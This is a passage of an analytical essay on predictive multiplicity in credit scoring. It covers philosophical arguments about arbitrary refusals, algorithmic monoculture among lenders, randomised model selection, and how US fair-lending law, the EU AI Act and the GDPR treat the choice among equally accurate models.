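Another reply is that a lender owes its applicants an accurate system overall, not a system whose every answer would survive a change of model. Creel and Hellman give the most careful version of this argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They ask what people might mean when they call a decision arbitrary, and whether each meaning describes a wrong:

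- The decision may be unpredictable. People have an interest in being able to plan, but a lender usually owes them predictability only if it has announced its criteria and they have relied on them.
- The decision may follow no rule. This rarely applies to a model, which gives the same answer every time it gets the same inputs.
- The decision may be unreasonable. Creel and Hellman think this is what most people mean, and it raises the question of whose reasons count.

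A reason for refusing credit could serve the public, the borrower or the lender. If lenders had a duty to lend in the public interest, breaking it would be wrong because it harmed the public, not because the refusal was arbitrary. The same goes for a duty to serve the borrower. That leaves the lender's own aims, so a refusal is arbitrary if it results from a method that serves the lender badly. One mistaken refusal doesn't prove this, since every method makes mistakes. The applicant would have to show that good evidence available to the lender favoured another method.

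Creel and Hellman find this complaint odd because it implies that the lender has a duty to pursue its own profit more efficiently, and they see no reason to think such a duty exists. They also reject the claim that the lender has failed to treat like cases alike. If two people are equally likely to repay and only one gets a loan, the model works less well than it could, so this too is a complaint about efficiency.

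By this definition, most predictive multiplicity isn't arbitrary, because a lender that picks one of several equally good models has served its own aims as well as it could. Black and colleagues call the choice arbitrary because nobody considered it. In the experiments on Adult and German Credit, a prediction is arbitrary when no fact about the person settles it. People using these different definitions could agree on every fact about a refusal and still disagree about whether it was arbitrary.

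The substantive disagreement is about how much a lender must do for applicants at its own expense. Creel and Hellman accept that people should consider the interests of those their actions affect. That may be enough to support a modest duty in many cases. Training a logistic regression 100 times and averaging the scores takes little compute and removes most of the influence of chance in training. A lender that doesn't do this leaves a decision that matters to the applicant partly to chance in order to save very little. Creel and Hellman could call this a failure of consideration rather than a wrong of arbitrariness, but that would make little difference to what the lender should do.

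Their account of explanations supports the same conclusion. They think a right to an explanation is useful because it helps expose forbidden reasons such as race, lets people correct errors in their data, and shows them how to qualify later. But the reasons can change with the random seed, as they did on German Credit. An applicant who spends a year improving what the lender named may find that the lender has since retrained its model and that something else now matters.

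Creel and Hellman make exceptions. A lender wrongs applicants if it breaks a promise about how it will decide, or if it refuses them because of their race, even where race helps predict repayment. They also think criminal justice involves special duties of accuracy. An ordinary loan application falls under none of these exceptions.

### Whether loan officers are more consistent

Loan officers presumably disagree about borderline applicants too. If they disagree more than models do, replacing them with a model could make lending less arbitrary even if the choice of model decides some cases.

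A study of US mortgages by Jiang, Lee and Maingi, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review, offers some indirect evidence. Working with a local loan officer raised approval rates by 0.64 percentage points for home purchases and 2.86 points for refinancing. In 2018–2019 that would have meant approving about 70,000 more purchases and nearly 200,000 more refinancings. The extra applicants did not appear to be riskier.

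These applicants' results depended on the officer's location, which is not a fact about them and had little to do with whether they would repay. If the effect is causal, at least 2.86% of refinancing decisions depended on it, and more did if having a local officer also led to some refusals. For comparison, logistic regressions and random forests must have disagreed about at least 5.9% of Hispanic mortgage applicants in Texas. The comparison is loose because a local officer may know more about the area, in which case the extra approvals reflect better information and not arbitrary decisions. The study also doesn't measure how often two officers would decide the same file differently, which a closer comparison would need.

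Even good evidence of human inconsistency would support only part of the reply. It would show that the model is no worse than what it replaced, which matters when deciding whether to automate, but it would not give a refused applicant a reason. Inconsistency is also much easier to address in models, because a lender can run each application through 101 models overnight but can't ask 101 officers to read each file.

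Inconsistent officers may be better for applicants in one respect. They make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one officer misjudges can try another officer or another bank.

### When every lender makes the same mistake

A refusal by one lender is a setback, but Creel and Hellman think arbitrariness becomes serious when every lender uses the same model, because a person it misjudges can't borrow anywhere. They argue that shutting someone out of an important part of life needs a justification. A lender's profits might not be enough even when the model is good, and when the model has picked up accidents in its training data, the lender doesn't have even that justification.

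The arithmetic shows why they worry more about lenders making the same errors than about the error rate. Suppose that 1,000 people who would repay and 1,000 who would default can all apply to five lenders, and that every lender misjudges 10% of each group. In one case all five lenders use the same model, and in the other their errors are independent.

| | One shared model | Five independent models |
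|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 500 | 500 |
| Good borrowers whom at least one lender refuses | 100 | about 410 |
| Good borrowers whom all five refuse | 100 | almost none |
| Defaulters whom at least one lender approves | 100 | about 410 |

The number of wrongful refusals is the same, but with independent models nobody bears all of them. This is why Black and colleagues describe predictive multiplicity as both a natural protection for applicants and a threat to the justification of any single refusal. The last row shows that using different models also helps people who will default find a lender that misjudges them. Lenders then lose more money and may charge everyone more.

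Real lenders fall somewhere between these cases, because they often buy from the same suppliers and learn from the same data. Creel and Hellman point out that using different companies' models may not help if those models were all trained on similar records. They compare this with image recognition, where many systems trained on one popular collection of photographs make the same odd mistakes, such as labelling a squirrel on a wet stone as a sea lion. Legal limits on which data lenders may use narrow the choice further.

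The automated underwriting software that US mortgage lenders adopted in the 1990s spread common credit standards across lenders and made house prices in different places move together more closely (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*). It also let households borrow more, so common standards didn't simply shut people out.

### Why lenders might converge anyway

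Lenders may each have good reason to share a model even when they would do better collectively without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, in a model of firms that hire from the same pool. In an invented example, two employers each hire one person from a large pool with a single outstanding candidate, and chance decides who picks first. Each employer's own interviewer ranks that candidate first 60% of the time. An algorithm available to both does so 70% of the time, and ranks the candidate second another 10% of the time.

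If both employers use the algorithm, one of them hires the outstanding candidate 80% of the time, or 40% each. If both use their own interviewers, the one who picks second may spot the candidate if the first one missed them, so the total is 60% + 40% × 60% = 84%, or 42% each. Yet each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. If the other uses the algorithm, an employer that relies on its interviewer gets the candidate less than 40% of the time. Both therefore adopt the more accurate tool and end up worse off, and the outstanding candidate is more likely to be hired by neither.

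Loans differ from jobs because a refused borrower can often get credit from someone at a higher price. Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2025), in *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data*, build this into a model of the whole credit market. Each borrower is good or bad, and also has an "opacity" between 0 and 1, meaning how hard it is for lenders to tell. A lender with precision α recognises a good borrower if

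opacity < β + α(1 − β)

where β sets how the lender's errors divide between wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. Suppose β is 0.5, opacity is spread evenly, and two lenders have precisions of 0.2 and 0.6. The less precise lender recognises good borrowers with opacity below 0.6 and wrongly refuses the other 40%. The more precise one recognises those below 0.8 and wrongly refuses 20%. All of the 20% are also among the 40%, so both lenders refuse them. If the same two lenders made independent errors, both would refuse only 8%.

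When errors overlap, the market in this model splits into three parts. Some lenders do fairly basic checks and charge a low rate. Others invest in better screening, lend to good borrowers who are hard to assess, and charge more. The rest don't screen at all and lend to anyone at a very high rate. A reliable borrower with an unusual record can end up with one of these last lenders and pay the same rate as people who will default. When Farboodi and colleagues make the errors independent, this split disappears and rates rise smoothly with the lender's precision.

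The newer paper by the same economists, *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies* (2026), also examines how overlap affects the average cost of borrowing. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* that overlapping errors can lower the rate at each level of screening skill and still raise the average, because more borrowing moves to the expensive lenders. For example, if 80% of borrowers pay 6% and the rest pay 22%, the average is 9.2%. If the rates fall to 5% and 20% but only 60% of borrowers get the lower one, the average rises to 11%.

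Everyone in the baseline version eventually gets credit, so the harm is a higher price, not the complete exclusion that Creel and Hellman have in mind. The higher price still harms people who would have repaid. These are theoretical results, and nobody has measured how far real lenders' errors overlap in this way.

A lender's errors can also help or hurt people who never apply to it. In the 2025 model, lenders with basic screening accept some bad borrowers by mistake, which leaves a better pool for the lenders of last resort and lowers the rates those lenders charge. If new lenders instead get better data on borrowers who are fairly easy to assess, they take the good ones, and the people left behind may pay more. Cheaper ways of assessing the hardest cases help those people. So variety among lenders isn't enough by itself, and it also matters which borrowers the extra models can assess well.

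Applicants also have to be able to shop around. *Learning How To Borrow in a Fintech World* (Gunsberg and Kuhnen, 2026) shows that the same applicant can get widely differing loan offers, so it helps to apply to several lenders. But lenders penalise people who apply repeatedly. A fourth or fifth application is therefore worth less than the table above assumes, and a wrongful refusal by the first lender does the applicant some harm even if the others would have judged them correctly.

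Black and colleagues object to relying on variety among lenders for a different reason. They read US credit laws as guarding against arbitrary decisions by each lender, whether or not the applicant can go elsewhere.

### Drawing lots openly

Remedies for arbitrariness at one lender can make an applicant more likely to be refused by every lender. Suppose 30% of the good models would approve an applicant. If five lenders each take a majority vote over the same set of models, all five refuse. If each lender instead independently picks one of the models at random, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. For this reason Black and colleagues suggest that a central authority such as a government, which has a special duty to be consistent, use majority voting, and that private lenders and employers each pick a model at random.

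Creel and Hellman go further and recommend drawing a model at random for each decision from a set of models that are all good enough. In their example, ten people in a pool of 1,000 are qualified for a job. One model misses only Juan and another misses only Alice. If every employer uses the same model, the person it misses never gets an interview. If the model is drawn anew for each decision, both have a chance, and everyone who gets an interview gets it because a good model picked them.

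In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that when there isn't enough of something to go round, a fair procedure often has to involve chance, because the people who miss out also have a claim to it. Suppose 100 people apply to a subsidised scheme that has money for 60 loans. The evidence clearly favours 50 of them, clearly counts against 30, and doesn't distinguish between the other 20. The scheme could lend to the 50 and draw lots among the 20 for the last ten loans, giving each an even chance.

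The argument fits an ordinary bank less well, because its loans aren't scarce in the same way. If it expects to make money on all 20 applicants, it can lend to them all. The lottery would at least sacrifice little accuracy, since majority votes on German Credit and Adult did no better than a coin flip for the people the networks disagreed about most.

It might seem that a lender already runs a lottery when it trains a network with a random seed. It differs from a fair one in several ways:

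- Nobody decided to use chance, so nobody can give a reason for using it.
- The odds don't follow the strength of people's claims. Two applicants may be equally likely to repay, but if one has a rare occupation, the networks may vary more about that person. One might get a loan under 90% of seeds and the other under 60%.
- The draw happens once, for everybody, before anyone applies. A person who loses will lose again at every application until the lender retrains, and a lender that sells its model to others spreads the same result.
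- The developer can look at the result and draw again. Someone who tries 50 seeds and keeps the one with the best test score, or the most convenient refusals, hasn't drawn lots at all.

Deliberately choosing one model at random and documenting the choice answers the complaint about intention. It also helps applicants who can go to other lenders, but not those who have only one. Drawing a new model for each decision would help the latter, but it brings back the objection by Gillis and colleagues that people would keep reapplying. An applicant with an even chance each time would have a 94% chance of at least one approval in four tries. The lender could prevent this by keeping each applicant's draw fixed for, say, six months.

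Applicants may not want a lottery. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed lay people for *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, using tasks that varied in their stakes and in how uncertain the outcome was. Respondents thought results were less fair when good models conflicted, but did not think this made it inappropriate to use a model. They strongly opposed both using just one of the models, as lenders usually do, and settling the conflict at random.

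A survey can't show whether an arbitrary refusal is a wrong, and people's answers may depend on how researchers describe the alternatives. Still, the respondents clearly disagreed with Creel and Hellman, who hold that a single lender's arbitrary choice is usually harmless. They just as clearly disliked the lottery that Creel, Hellman and Jain propose as a remedy for the larger harm. A lender that adopts a lottery because it is fairer would have to persuade its applicants of that, and those who lose the draw will probably be the hardest to convince.

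## What lending and AI law asks of the choice of model

Neither the main US law on fair lending nor the EU's law on AI forbids a lender to choose arbitrarily between equally accurate models. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination on listed grounds, including race, sex, age and income from public assistance. Lenders apply it through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's detailed rules, Regulation B, which *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) revised in April 2026. Regulation B generally lets a lender consider any information it has obtained, as long as it doesn't use the information to discriminate on one of the listed grounds, which don't include a random seed.

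Black and colleagues interpret US credit laws as protecting against arbitrary decisions, but only indirectly. An applicant who was refused credit because of the choice of model has to rely on duties that lawmakers created for other purposes, such as the duty to give reasons.

### Reasons for a refusal

A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. The CFPB thinks giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

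A lender's duty to give reasons for a refusal covers only the model it used. If an equally accurate model would have approved the applicant, the lender doesn't have to say so. The lender also couldn't give its choice of model as the reason, because that choice is not a factor in the score.

Lenders may choose among several methods of picking the reasons for a refusal. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and names the factors with the largest shortfalls. Of the two invented models in the opening section, one adds 0.3 for each year in the current job and subtracts 0.5 for each late payment, and the other uses 0.2 and 0.6. The applicant with four years in the job and two late payments scores 0.55 on the first and 0.40 on the second, so both models refuse at a threshold of 0.6. Suppose the average applicant has six years in the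 job and one late payment.

| | Weights 0.3 and −0.5 | Weights 0.2 and −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost on time in the job | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Points lost on late payments | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Main reason for the refusal | time in the job | late payments |

Each reason accurately describes a model, and a lender could lawfully send either. Even a single model can produce different reasons, because the CFPB also lets lenders compare the applicant with people who only just passed.

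Under the same interpretation, when a score falls into a "gray band" and a loan officer then refuses the application, the lender's reasons must come from both the scoring system and the officer's review. This would probably also apply to a lender that abstains when its models disagree and passes the case to its staff. The lender would then have to name factors from an ensemble that gave no answer. That is fairly easy if the ensemble averages the scores of linear models, since the lender can average their weights too. It is harder with a vote among 101 decision trees that rely on different variables.

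In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars that had given lenders guidance on this, one from 2022 on refusals based on complex algorithms and one from 2023 on the notices that lenders send. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2022 circular among the withdrawn documents, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The duty itself remains the same, and the April 2026 amendments did not change the section on notices.

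### Conflicting reasons from equally good models

In 2022, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, examined how far explanations change when a lender or insurer swaps one good model for another. They used Shapley values, a popular way to divide a prediction among the variables behind it. A variable's Shapley value is the average change in the score when one adds the applicant's own value for that variable, taken over all combinations of the other variables. With M variables and a model f,

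Shapley value of variable k = (1/M) × Σ over S of [f(S and k) − f(S)] / C(M − 1, |S|)

Here S runs over every set of variables that leaves out k, and C(M − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. f(S) is the average score when the variables in S keep the applicant's values and the others take values from a reference group. For a linear model, the Shapley value of k is its weight times the applicant's value minus the average, or weight × (value − average). The points lost in the table above are therefore Shapley values with the minus sign removed.

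On three risk-assessment data sets, Brunet and colleagues found that approximately equivalent models could give inconsistent and even contradictory explanations. Two explanations contradict each other when one model counts a variable in the applicant's favour and the other counts it against them. This is a stronger disagreement than in the earlier result on German Credit, where networks with different seeds shared only about a quarter of their top five inputs.

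The reasons for a decision can conflict between models that make the same decision. Brunet and colleagues trained 200 neural networks on artificial data, changing only the seed, and kept the best 3%, which had validation accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%. For some data points, these networks agreed closely on the prediction but differed widely on which change to the inputs would raise it. A lender that audits its models only by counting the decisions that change from one model to another would miss these differences.

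For linear models, one can work out when a contradiction is possible. Brunet and colleagues consider a regression with a penalty α on large weights, and allow the error to rise by at most ε above the minimum. If a variable is unrelated to the others, its weight can then move in either direction by up to

√(ε / (variance of the variable + α))

If a variable has a variance of 1, the penalty is negligible, and the average squared error may rise by 0.001, the variable's weight can move by 0.032. Suppose the best weight is 0.05, meaning that one standard deviation more of the variable raises the predicted chance of repaying by five percentage points. Then a higher value raises the predicted chance in every good model. But if the variable has a correlation of 0.9 with another one, its weight can move by 0.073, because the other variable can make up for most of the change. In some good models, a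 higher value will then lower the predicted chance. Many variables on a loan application overlap like this, for example income and savings.

An applicant might never find out about such a contradiction, because two lenders whose models treat a variable in opposite ways could send identical notices. Under the CFPB's interpretation, a lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the application, so the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

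### Advice that holds after a change of model

Regulation B doesn't require lenders to tell people how to qualify next time. A lender that wants to do so has the same problem, since advice based on one model may fail under the next. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, offer a method for finding advice that works for the whole set of good models. For linear models, they approximate this set by an ellipsoid around the best model's weights, which allows them to calculate the worst score that any model in it would give. They then look for the smallest change to an application x that satisfies

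best model's total for x − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ threshold

where ε is the margin on the training error and H is a matrix that measures how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from the best ones. The square root is large when the good models disagree about applications like x. Suppose the threshold is 0 and paying off one debt would bring the best model's total to 0.2. If the square root is 0.3, some good model would still refuse, so the applicant needs to do more.

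Turbal and colleagues tested the method on nine data sets, including German Credit and a set of lending records from the credit-scoring company FICO. For these two, the advice was to match the nearest person in the training data whose application was safe under all the models. The table gives results for neural networks and measures the size of a change as a distance, where moving one numerical variable by one standard deviation counts as 1.

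| Data and method | Advice worked for all retrained networks | Size of change | Advice worked for all networks with altered weights | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, ElliCE | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 5.06 |
| FICO, Delta-robustness | 100% | 4.00 | 96% | 5.70 |
| FICO, T:Rex | 83% | 3.12 | 0% | 2.77 |
| German Credit, ElliCE | 100% | 3.48 | 100% | 4.00 |
| German Credit, Delta-robustness | 98% | 3.45 | 100% | 3.99 |
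| German Credit, T:Rex | 99% | 3.47 | 99% | 4.23 |

On the FICO records, the ElliCE advice that survived altered weights required people to make changes 83% larger than the T:Rex advice, which never survived them. On German Credit, the three methods performed about equally well. All the competing methods were also designed to withstand model changes, so these results don't show how often ordinary advice fails.

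The guarantee covers only the ellipsoid, which approximates the set of good models. For neural networks, it covers only changes to the last layer of weights with the earlier layers fixed, but a lender that retrains a network changes all of them. Someone also has to specify which features people can change. The method first suggested that one German Credit borrower change their age. After Turbal and colleagues marked age as fixed, it suggested a smaller and shorter loan.

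### Discrimination without intent

A lender can apply the same rule to everyone and still refuse far more people in one group than in another. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, this can be unlawful discrimination even if unintended, unless the lender has a legitimate business reason for the rule. The US Supreme Court accepted the doctrine for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and from 1977 Regulation B recognised it for credit as the "effects test".

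The CFPB has now removed the effects test from Regulation B. It proposed the change in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the change unchanged on 22 April 2026. Since 21 July 2026, the regulation has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test.

The legal dispute is over whether the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers effects as well as motives. The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other grounds. The Fair Housing Act covers actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this phrase refers to consequences and not only to motives. The CFPB concludes that "on the basis of" doesn't refer to effects, and that a 1976 Senate report recommending *Griggs* as a guide can't make up for the missing words. Opponents reply that Congress wrote the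 Equal Credit Opportunity Act soon after *Griggs*, in which the Court used the phrase "on the basis of". They can also point to the 2015 case, in which the Court applied disparate impact to a section of the Fair Housing Act on home loans that has no wording about effects either. The CFPB answers that this section is close to one that has such wording.

The CFPB also worries that fear of liability would lead lenders to take race into account, or to avoid new methods whose effects on protected groups they can't predict. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review for Congress, reports that the CFPB expects lower compliance costs but has no data to quantify them. The CFPB also says, according to the review, that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

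Two groups of plaintiffs have sued over the rule. The first, which sued in May 2026, includes two firms that help companies detect and reduce bias in credit models. It didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, and the two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second case in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026). Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so either case could restore the doctrine. Until then, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders that follow the CFPB's rules in good faith.

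Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws, including the Fair Housing Act for home loans and some states' own rules. New Jersey recently adopted such a rule, and Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes the lenders' argument that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices.

### A duty to look for a fairer model

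Disparate impact law bears on the choice of model because a plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that would serve the lender's need about as well with a smaller gap between groups. This step comes after the plaintiff has shown that the lender's practice falls more heavily on a protected group and the lender has shown that the practice serves a legitimate need.

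*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* builds on this to argue that the companies that develop and use models should have a duty to search for less discriminatory ones before anyone sues. A lender can hardly call its model's gap necessary when a reasonable search would have turned up an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. The plaintiff is also badly placed to search, because the lender has the data and the training code.

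How far such a duty goes is open to dispute. Under the standard of reasonableness that Laufer and colleagues favour, a lender would probably not be liable just because a plaintiff later built a fairer model. The stopping rule of Hays and colleagues could help the lender show that it had searched enough.

Regulation B has not supported this duty since July 2026, though the argument still applies to home loans and in states with their own rules. For other loans, the more important question now is whether a lender may search at all. Regulation B forbids scoring systems to use any protected characteristic except age as a variable, which rules out methods like the direct search on German Credit that used each person's group to make the decision. A lender could instead train 100 models without such variables and pick the one with the smallest racial gap. Under the new official comment, neutral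 criteria are unlawful if they work as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

A critic could say that this lender chose its model to advantage a group. The lender could answer that no applicant's race affects their score, and that it only declined to use a model with an unnecessary disadvantage built in. The comment's wording doesn't settle who is right. Several industry commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate their applicants' demographics, partly because other laws continue to impose disparate-impact liability. A lender making both mortgages and car loans may therefore have a strong reason to search for fairer mortgage models and a reason to be wary of doing the same for car loans.

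Neither version of the law helps most people whom a model arbitrarily refuses credit, because disparate impact concerns gaps between groups, and different models can reach different decisions about many individuals without any such gap.

### Checking that a model still works

Regulation B also requires a lender that uses an applicant's age as a predictive variable to have a statistically sound scoring system and to recheck it often enough to keep it sound. The CFPB suggests comparing late-payment rates across score bands, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble the people whose data the lender used to validate the system. If the system no longer predicts risk soundly, the lender has to adjust it.

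Two models that disagree about many people can both pass this test. Suppose each gives a score of about 0.8 to 100 borrowers, and 80 in each group repay. Both models are sound in that band even if only half the borrowers in one group are also in the other. The standard may even create some arbitrary changes, because a lender that retrains a model to restore its accuracy will usually change the decisions for some applicants whose circumstances haven't changed, and the standard doesn't require the lender to count them.

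A lender that buys a system built on other companies' records must validate it on its own records once it has them. This protects applicants from a model unsuited to them, but a lender with as few records as the Credit Approval data set can't reliably tell which of several similar models is best.

Bank supervisors have gone a little further. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that long shaped how US banks manage their models. It treated comparison with alternative approaches as a basic part of building a model and called for critical review by people who hadn't built it. Banks that followed this advice would often have had several good models, so with little extra work they could have counted the applicants on whom those models disagreed. The guidance dealt mainly with losses to the bank from bad models, and didn't call for such a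 count.

### Credit scoring as a high-risk use in the EU

The EU's AI Act lists systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals among its high-risk uses, with an exception for detecting fraud. Providers, who develop a system, have most of the duties, and deployers, who use it, have fewer. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

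Article 15 will require high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. This doesn't mention conflicts between models. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that the Act nevertheless calls for information about them. Their argument has four steps:

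1. "Accuracy" in the Act means more than the share of correct predictions. The European Commission, in its request for technical standards, defined it as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for.
2. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, a provider's technical file for the authorities must cover the system's accuracy for "specific persons". Under Article 13, the instructions for deployers must cover this too, "when appropriate".
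3. If good models split evenly over a person, none of them can make a reliable prediction for that person, however accurate they are overall.
4. Reporting how much the models conflict about each person is therefore one way to meet these duties.

The second step is the weakest. The full phrase in both provisions is "specific persons or groups of persons", and Frohnapfel and colleagues leave out the last four words when they quote it. A provider could argue that it complies by reporting accuracy separately for groups such as younger and older applicants. The words "when appropriate" give it even more leeway. Frohnapfel and colleagues write at one point that performance information "might" extend to individuals, but their summary treats this as a requirement.

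They also acknowledge that the Act has no criteria for choosing which persons to report on, and that a company selling a scoring system can't know who will apply to the banks that buy it. They therefore suggest that providers give banks a tool to measure conflict for each new applicant, though they concede that this goes beyond what the Act requires of deployers. Technical standards will probably matter more than either reading of the text. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply, so if those standards require only figures for groups, few providers will have a reason to do more.

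### Measuring conflict for one person

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a simple measure, the conflict ratio. It is the share of good models that side with the minority about a person:

conflict ratio = min(models that approve, models that refuse) / all good models

The ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. A ratio of c corresponds to a disagreement of 4c(1 − c), so a ratio of 0.4 gives a disagreement of 0.96. The minimum self-consistency that Cooper and colleagues used on Adult corresponds to a ratio of about 0.14. For a whole data set, Frohnapfel and colleagues count the share of people whose ratio is above some level δ. When δ is zero, this share is roughly the ambiguity. A higher δ leaves out people for whom only a few models differ from the majority.

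They tested how best to collect the models, using artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Half of the points lay in a region where the two outcomes were mixed at random, so that the models ought to split evenly over them. The other half were easy to predict. They trained decision trees with varying settings and seeds, under four conditions:

| Training data | Number of trees | Conflicts found in the mixed region |
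|---|---|---|
| The same 8,000 points each time | 10,000 | far too few |
| 800 points redrawn from those 8,000 | 200 | most |
| 800 points redrawn from those 8,000 | 10,000 | most |
| 8,000 new points each time | 10,000 | nearly all |

Changing the data mattered more than training more models. Two hundred trees trained on resampled data found far more conflicts than 10,000 trees trained on identical data. A similar test on US census records, where the task was to predict whether someone has a job, also found the fewest conflicts when every tree had the same training data. In that test, resampling gave results close to those from drawing fresh data each time. This is useful to lenders because they can easily resample their own records, and an audit that changes only the random seed may report far too little conflict.

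But the models in these tests were not all equally good. Frohnapfel and colleagues kept every tree whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best one's. On the census records, the best tree was 77.6% accurate, so the set could include trees at 67.6%. A lender has an obvious reason to reject those, so their disagreement with the best tree isn't evidence of an arbitrary choice. The best score on the artificial data, 78.2%, was probably luck. No model can be right more than about 75% of the time there, because half of the points have a 50% chance of either outcome, but the luckiest of 10,000 trees on 2,000 test points would be expected to score about 78%.

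The same artificial data also show that a low conflict ratio doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the provider used logistic regression instead of trees, the model would draw a straight line through the middle of the mixed region, and nearly the same line after every retraining. Almost everyone in the region would have a conflict ratio near zero, although the model would be right about only half of them. A provider could thus report excellent "individual performance" for people whose outcomes it can't predict. The conflict ratio is a good measure of how much a person's result depends on the choice of model, but it can be badly wrong as a measure of accuracy for that person, which is what the Act mentions.

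### Scores as decisions under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to credit scores, independently of the AI Act. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It allows them only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person has given explicit consent. In those cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

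In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract. The court rejected the argument of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that it only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. An agency that sells scores to many banks can therefore be responsible for the outcome under Article 22 of the GDPR. This matters most where several lenders use the same score and so repeat the same error. The ruling does not entitle people to a particular score, or to the score another good model would have given them.

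The Court ruled on explanations in February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

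These explanations, like the reasons under US law, concern only the model that produced the score. But the duty to explain the procedure could extend beyond that model if the procedure involves chance. A lender that drew a model at random for each applicant, as Creel and Hellman recommend, would presumably have to disclose the draw. A lender that trained one network with one seed would probably not have to disclose the seed, even though the seed can affect the result just as much.

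The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states were to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right better suited to arbitrary refusals. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention, including an explanation and a review of the decision. A reviewer who sees only the score can do little more than confirm it. If the lender has measured how often its good models disagree about the applicant, the reviewer can at least tell whether the refusal depended on the choice of model.
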